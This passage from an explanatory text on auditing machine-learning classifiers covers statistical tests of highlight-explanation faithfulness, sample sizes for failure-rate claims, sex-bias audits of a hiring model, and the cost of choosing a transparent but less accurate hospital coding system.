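3. Compare with random passages. For each summary, the hospital picks 100 other passages of 14 consecutive words and removes them one at a time. The highlight passes if removing it lowers the probability more than removing at least 95 of the others does.
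4. Fix the threshold before seeing any results. The hospital might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 80%, both overall and for every major group of codes.
5. Test a random sample and report the results by category and subgroup. The sample should come from the summaries the hospital actually handles, and the subgroups might include patients' sex, language and hospital department.
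6. Repeat the test with a new sample after each model update. A change to the prompt or the type of document also calls for a new test.

The random passages are a baseline for judging a result. Highlights chosen at random would pass at most about 6% of the time, or 24 times in 400.

Suppose that 340 of 400 sampled highlights pass (all the results here are invented). The pass rate is 85%. With $\hat p$ for the pass rate and $n$ for the sample size, the usual approximate 95% interval is

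$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.85 \pm 0.035,$$

or about 81.5% to 88.5%. This meets the 80% requirement but would miss one of 85% or 90%. A hospital that chose its threshold afterwards could easily persuade itself that 80% had been enough all along. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many highlights, or 1,600.

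The overall rate can also hide a high failure rate for rare codes. Suppose 276 of 300 highlights for common codes passed (92%), but only 64 of 100 for rare codes did (64%). The interval for the rare codes runs from about 55% to 73%, well below the threshold. The hospital could present highlights as influential passages for common codes and omit them for rare ones, where coders may be less able to notice a mistake.

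With many subgroups, some will look bad by chance. If the hospital compares 20 equally good groups with the average, about one will appear significantly different at the 95% level. It should test any group that looks bad again on new summaries, rather than ignore the result or treat it as proven.

A pass rate of 85% may be acceptable for directing a coder's attention, but a hospital that gives patients reasons might want to claim that fewer than 1% are false. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of finding no failures in $n$ random cases would be $0.99^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the hospital needs

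$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

It therefore has to check about 300 cases and find no failures. If one case fails, it needs about 473 cases to make the same claim.

A method that meets the standard can still easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 cases is only about 22%. A larger test that allows a few failures would be fairer. The hospital must decide beforehand how many cases to test and how many failures to allow, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually approve some bad methods.

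Making the claim separately for each code is also impractical. Mullenbach and colleagues' classifier covers nearly 9,000 codes, so reviewing 300 cases for each would take almost 2.7 million checks. The same calculation applies to the error rate of automated codes, so a hospital can probably establish a rate below 1% for its most common codes but not for most of the rare ones.

Even the smaller test requires 81,200 runs for 400 summaries, because each summary needs one run in its original form, 101 with a passage deleted and 101 with a passage replaced. This would be easy with a small classifier, but the cost might matter with a large language model. The hospital could use fewer random passages, but the comparison for each summary would be less precise.

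### Auditing the classifier directly

An auditor can skip the explanations and test the classifier's behavior. One method is to swap or delete the words that reveal an applicant's sex and count how many decisions change. Swaps have to be consistent, because an application in which "Mr. Jones" is a former president of a women's engineering society may change the decision for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

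Suppose an auditor makes such swaps in 1,000 applications and 12 decisions change. In 10 of the 12, the male version does better. If neither sex had an advantage, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen only about 4% of the time. The classifier seems to favor men, but explicit signs of sex rarely decide the outcome.

The auditor can also compare error rates. Suppose independent recruiters judged 200 of the women and 300 of the men to be qualified, and the classifier rejected 50 of those women (25%) and 45 of those men (15%). The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points. If the classifier had rejected these women at the same rate as the men, it would have rejected 30 of them, 20 fewer than it did. Explicit signs of sex can account for at most 10 of those 20 extra rejections, because the swap helped the male version only 10 times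 in total. The rest must have another source, such as the names of women's colleges or chance.

Each method misses something the other can find. Swapping or deleting words tests only those the auditor thought of, and error rates can't show whether one applicant lost a place because of her sex.

The two methods can also fail together. If recruiters undervalue women's experience, they may judge fewer women to be qualified, and a classifier that repeats their mistake will appear accurate. Two groups can have the same overall error rate even though the errors are mostly wrongful rejections in one and wrongful acceptances in the other, so the auditor has to count the two kinds separately. The results also apply only to the version tested, and an employer could give the auditor a different classifier from the one it uses unless the auditor can rerun past decisions and confirm that the outputs match.

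Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to them, and institutions may not be free to use data on race, religion or health. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make this easier in Europe by allowing providers and deployers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the provision explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

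### The cost of refusing a more accurate system

An unfaithful heatmap is a reason to stop presenting it as an explanation, but not necessarily to stop using the classifier. Rejecting an accurate classifier also harms people, but they are harder to identify because nobody knows which errors it would have prevented.

Suppose a hospital makes 100,000 coding decisions a year. An opaque classifier would get 4,000 of them wrong and a transparent one 6,000, so choosing the transparent one would add 2,000 errors a year. To justify that choice, the hospital would have to show that transparency prevents or repairs enough harm to make up for the extra errors.

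The transparent classifier's explanations might help coders catch more errors. If coders catch 20% of the opaque classifier's errors, 3,200 remain. The transparent classifier would leave fewer only if coders caught more than about 47% of its errors. That is possible, but the studies of people shown highlights give little reason to expect it. A hospital should measure how many errors its own coders catch with each classifier before accepting the transparent one's extra errors.

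It also matters which patients the errors affect. Suppose that 10,000 of the decisions concern patients whose summaries are translations, and that the opaque classifier gets 1,200 of these wrong, compared with 700 for the transparent one. The opaque classifier is better overall but worse for these patients, who may already find it hard to dispute a mistake. The hospital could use the opaque classifier for most summaries and send translated ones to human coders. Using the transparent classifier for everyone would prevent 500 errors for patients with translated summaries but cause 2,500 more for other patients.

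A hospital should also compare the classifier with the coders who now make the decisions. Coders make mistakes too, but a patient can question them, and different coders tend to make different mistakes, while a classifier may repeat one mistake in every similar summary. A hospital that is unsure could first run the classifier alongside its coders without acting on its output. This would delay the benefits but reveal many of these mistakes before they affect anyone.

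The choice is harder for a lender, because greater accuracy does not excuse it from giving accurate reasons for a refusal. If the lender can't identify those reasons by testing changes to each application, it could use the opaque classifier only to approve loans and pass all other applications to staff who don't see its score. The staff could then state their own reasons for any refusal. This would cost more than automatic refusals, and some applicants would wait longer for a decision. The lender would also have to check whom the classifier approves, since a group it rarely approves would bear most of the delay.
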